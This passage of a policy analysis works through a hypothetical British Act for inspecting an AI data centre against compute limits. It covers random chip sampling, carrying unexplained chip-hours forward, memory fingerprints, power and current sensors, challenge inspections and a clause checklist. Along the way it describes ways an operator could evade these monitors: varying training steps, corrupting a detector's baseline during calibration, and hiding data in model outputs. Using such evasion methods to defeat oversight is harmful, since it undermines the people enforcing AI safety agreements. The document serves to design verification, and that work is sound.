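The formula works only if the chips are chosen at random. If the operator can predict which chips the inspectors will check, it can put genuine ones there. The operator may also suspect the inspectors of steering towards a particular customer's racks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a "coin-flip protocol" to generate random numbers when neither side trusts the other to choose them. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and a computer combines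 them. The same method could select the chips at Northmoor. None of the Acts has a rule on how to draw a sample.

Choosing whole servers would save time but weaken the result. H100s often come eight to a server, so 37 servers contain 296 chips. But if the operator had faked entire servers, the inspectors would be making only 37 independent checks, and their chance of finding a false entry when 1% are false would fall from 95% to 31%.

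The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a fake when they see one. If they spot only half of them, they need 598 checks.

Some mismatches will be innocent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, Northmoor would replace about 225 chips a year. If the inventory were a year out of date, a sample of 299 would have a 74% chance of including at least one replaced chip. With monthly updates, the chance would never exceed about 11%. The imaginary Act should require frequent updates and treat a single mismatch as a reason to check more chips, not as proof of cheating.

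### The log check

A perfect count of the chips would not show whether they had been used to serve customers or to train an unapproved model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that data-centre inspections will probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips keep logs of their activity.

Northmoor has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a run needs about 69 million to reach the limit. Suppose the inspectors account for 88 million of the available chip-hours by checking the operator's logs and repeating some of the work. The remaining 20 million could have supplied about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the limit, so Northmoor passes.

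But if 20 million chip-hours also go unexplained in each of the next three quarters, the total reaches 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. Someone could have used those hours for a slow training run, even though the site passed every inspection. The authority would have to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one visit to the next. The stock accounts in the 2019 nuclear regulations are a partial model for this.

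The inspectors also need evidence beyond the operator's own records, which it could falsify. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip should record a fingerprint of its memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and match the fingerprints to the developer's training records. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, checking about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations.

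That is a surprisingly small number, but the method would need chip software that records the fingerprints reliably. The method also counts a fingerprint as evidence only if the chip recorded it after the run passed the limit, so the 90% applies to runs that continue to twice the limit. Inspectors who wanted to stop a run earlier would have to set a lower threshold and check more chips.

Electricity meters could be ready sooner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm training produces in a whole site's power use. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best way to hide a run was to vary the amount of work in each training step, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs.

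Varying the steps also made small-scale training less efficient, so the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If the same penalty applied at Northmoor, a 58-day project would take 112 to 212 days. But the simulations compare training with serving customers, whereas Northmoor's customers may lawfully train smaller models. A site meter might not show whether one run or several had used the power.

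*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor that measures the current flowing to a chip. A program learned the pattern of permitted work and then detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with that work, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip at Northmoor had a sensor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 136,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

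Kimpson found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program may later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the first recording of permitted work. Section 25(3) of the 1996 Act is a model for maintaining the sensors, but the imaginary Act would need a new duty to give inspectors a genuine sample of permitted work.

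### The challenge visit: a locked hall

Some months later, another state claims that a developer carried out an undeclared run at Northmoor during the same 90 days. A large declared site is a plausible place for such a run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that violators might do forbidden research on small secret clusters and then move to large monitored ones for the final training, because the training needs far more computing power.

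The treaty body gives 12 hours' notice. The operator must immediately stop deleting logs and start recording its outgoing network traffic, a duty with no precedent in the existing Acts. Recording would not stop every leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a site with 200,000 chips could, at worst, hide about 40 megabits a second in its models' answers to customers. Northmoor could hide about 10 megabits a second, so sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take nine days, much longer than deleting the evidence.

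The Secretary of State issues an authorisation modelled on section 25, except that the imaginary Act requires it within hours. The operator admits the inspectors to four of its five halls but refuses to open the fifth, which holds 12,000 chips, saying that a bank's confidential data is inside. The escort makes an offer modelled on section 5 of the 2000 Act, to cover the screens and let the inspectors check ten racks chosen at random, but the operator still refuses.

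Before anyone forces the door, the inspectors should work out whether the hall could have put the site over the limit. Its chips could have run for 25.9 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the 20 million unexplained chip-hours from the routine visit were all in the other halls, the two amounts together could have supplied about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit. In 8-bit arithmetic they could have supplied 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above it, so the inspectors can't clear Northmoor without seeing the hall or its records.

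The operator has probably committed an offence under a clause modelled on section 26. Section 25(6) lets the police use reasonable force to open the door. British officials could also seek a warrant like the one in section 29. If the disks are encrypted, the closest model is section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

If the inspectors still can't read the records, the treaty could treat the refusal as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume that a refusal conceals a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption makes sense between governments but would be much harder to defend in a British criminal court, where prosecutors have to prove that the company carried out the run.

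### The challenge visit: records abroad

The developer accused of the run keeps its training data and model snapshots in Singapore. A notice modelled on section 22 would not clearly bind a company with no presence in Britain. A warrant like the one in the 2000 Act might cover the files if staff at Northmoor could open them, but the developer could cancel their login.

None of the Acts solves this problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly concludes that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. The imaginary treaty would have to require Singapore to obtain the records and hand them over quickly.

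The imaginary Act could make the records less important by allowing Northmoor's operator to rent out large amounts of chip time only if the customer left digital fingerprints of its training snapshots in Britain as the work took place. The fingerprints would not replace the records, but they would show whether the developer had altered the records before they arrived from Singapore.

If the records never arrived and the fifth hall's disks stayed encrypted, the inspectors could not honestly report that the run took place. They could still report how many chip-hours remained unexplained, what the operator and developer had refused to provide, and whether Britain had used all the powers in its Act.

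### A checklist for the Act

The clauses in the first group need little more than new definitions. Those in the second group have a useful model, but it would fail at Northmoor without changes. Those in the third have no adequate model in the four Acts or the older nuclear Acts.

| Group | Clause | Nearest model | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied almost unchanged | Make people with relevant information come forward | 1996 Act, section 23; 2000 Act, section 3 | Name operators, chip owners, cloud providers and developers |
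| Copied almost unchanged | Override promises of confidentiality when answering a notice | 2000 Act, section 2 | None |
| Copied almost unchanged | Show the occupier the authorisation | 1996 Act, section 25(7) | Include the companies that own the equipment |
| Copied almost unchanged | Change the inspection area during a visit | 1996 Act, section 25(11) | None |
| Copied almost unchanged | Let police help the escort and use reasonable force | 1996 Act, section 25(4) and (6) | None |
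| Adapted | Keep records | 1996 Act, section 22(2) | Three years, starting before training begins |
| Adapted | Enter large declared sites | 1978 Act, section 2; 2000 Act, section 5 | Allow entry at any hour if monitoring fails |
| Adapted | Authorise challenge inspections | 1996 Act, section 25(1) and (2) | "Must" instead of "may", with a deadline |
| Adapted | Install and protect instruments | 1996 Act, sections 25(3) and 26(1) | Require power, a network connection and a supervised first recording |
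| Adapted | Delay court challenges | 1996 Act, section 25(8) and (9) | End the delay after a few days |
| Adapted | Punish obstruction | 1996 Act, section 26 | Add prison and penalties linked to turnover or computing |
| Adapted | Search premises and read encrypted data | 1996 Act, section 29; Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, section 49 | Cover data stored elsewhere and treaty inspections |
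| Adapted | Protect secrets | 1996 Act, sections 27 and 32; 2000 Act, section 6 | Punish copying, and keep devices that have held data on site |
| Adapted | Pay the costs of an inspection | 1996 Act, section 28 | Require payment after a challenge inspection that finds no breach, if the company cooperated |
| New | Count operations towards the limit | None | Cover number formats, types of chip and runs across several sites |
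| New | Carry unexplained chip-hours forward | Only a partial model, in the 2019 nuclear regulations | Add them up across visits and sites |
| New | Draw random samples | None | Let neither side control the choice |
| New | Preserve data from the moment of notice | None | Ban deletion and record outgoing traffic |
| New | Keep fingerprints of foreign customers' training in Britain | None | Make this a condition of renting chips |
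| New | Ban inspectors from copying model weights | None in the Acts | Apply the ban to every inspection |
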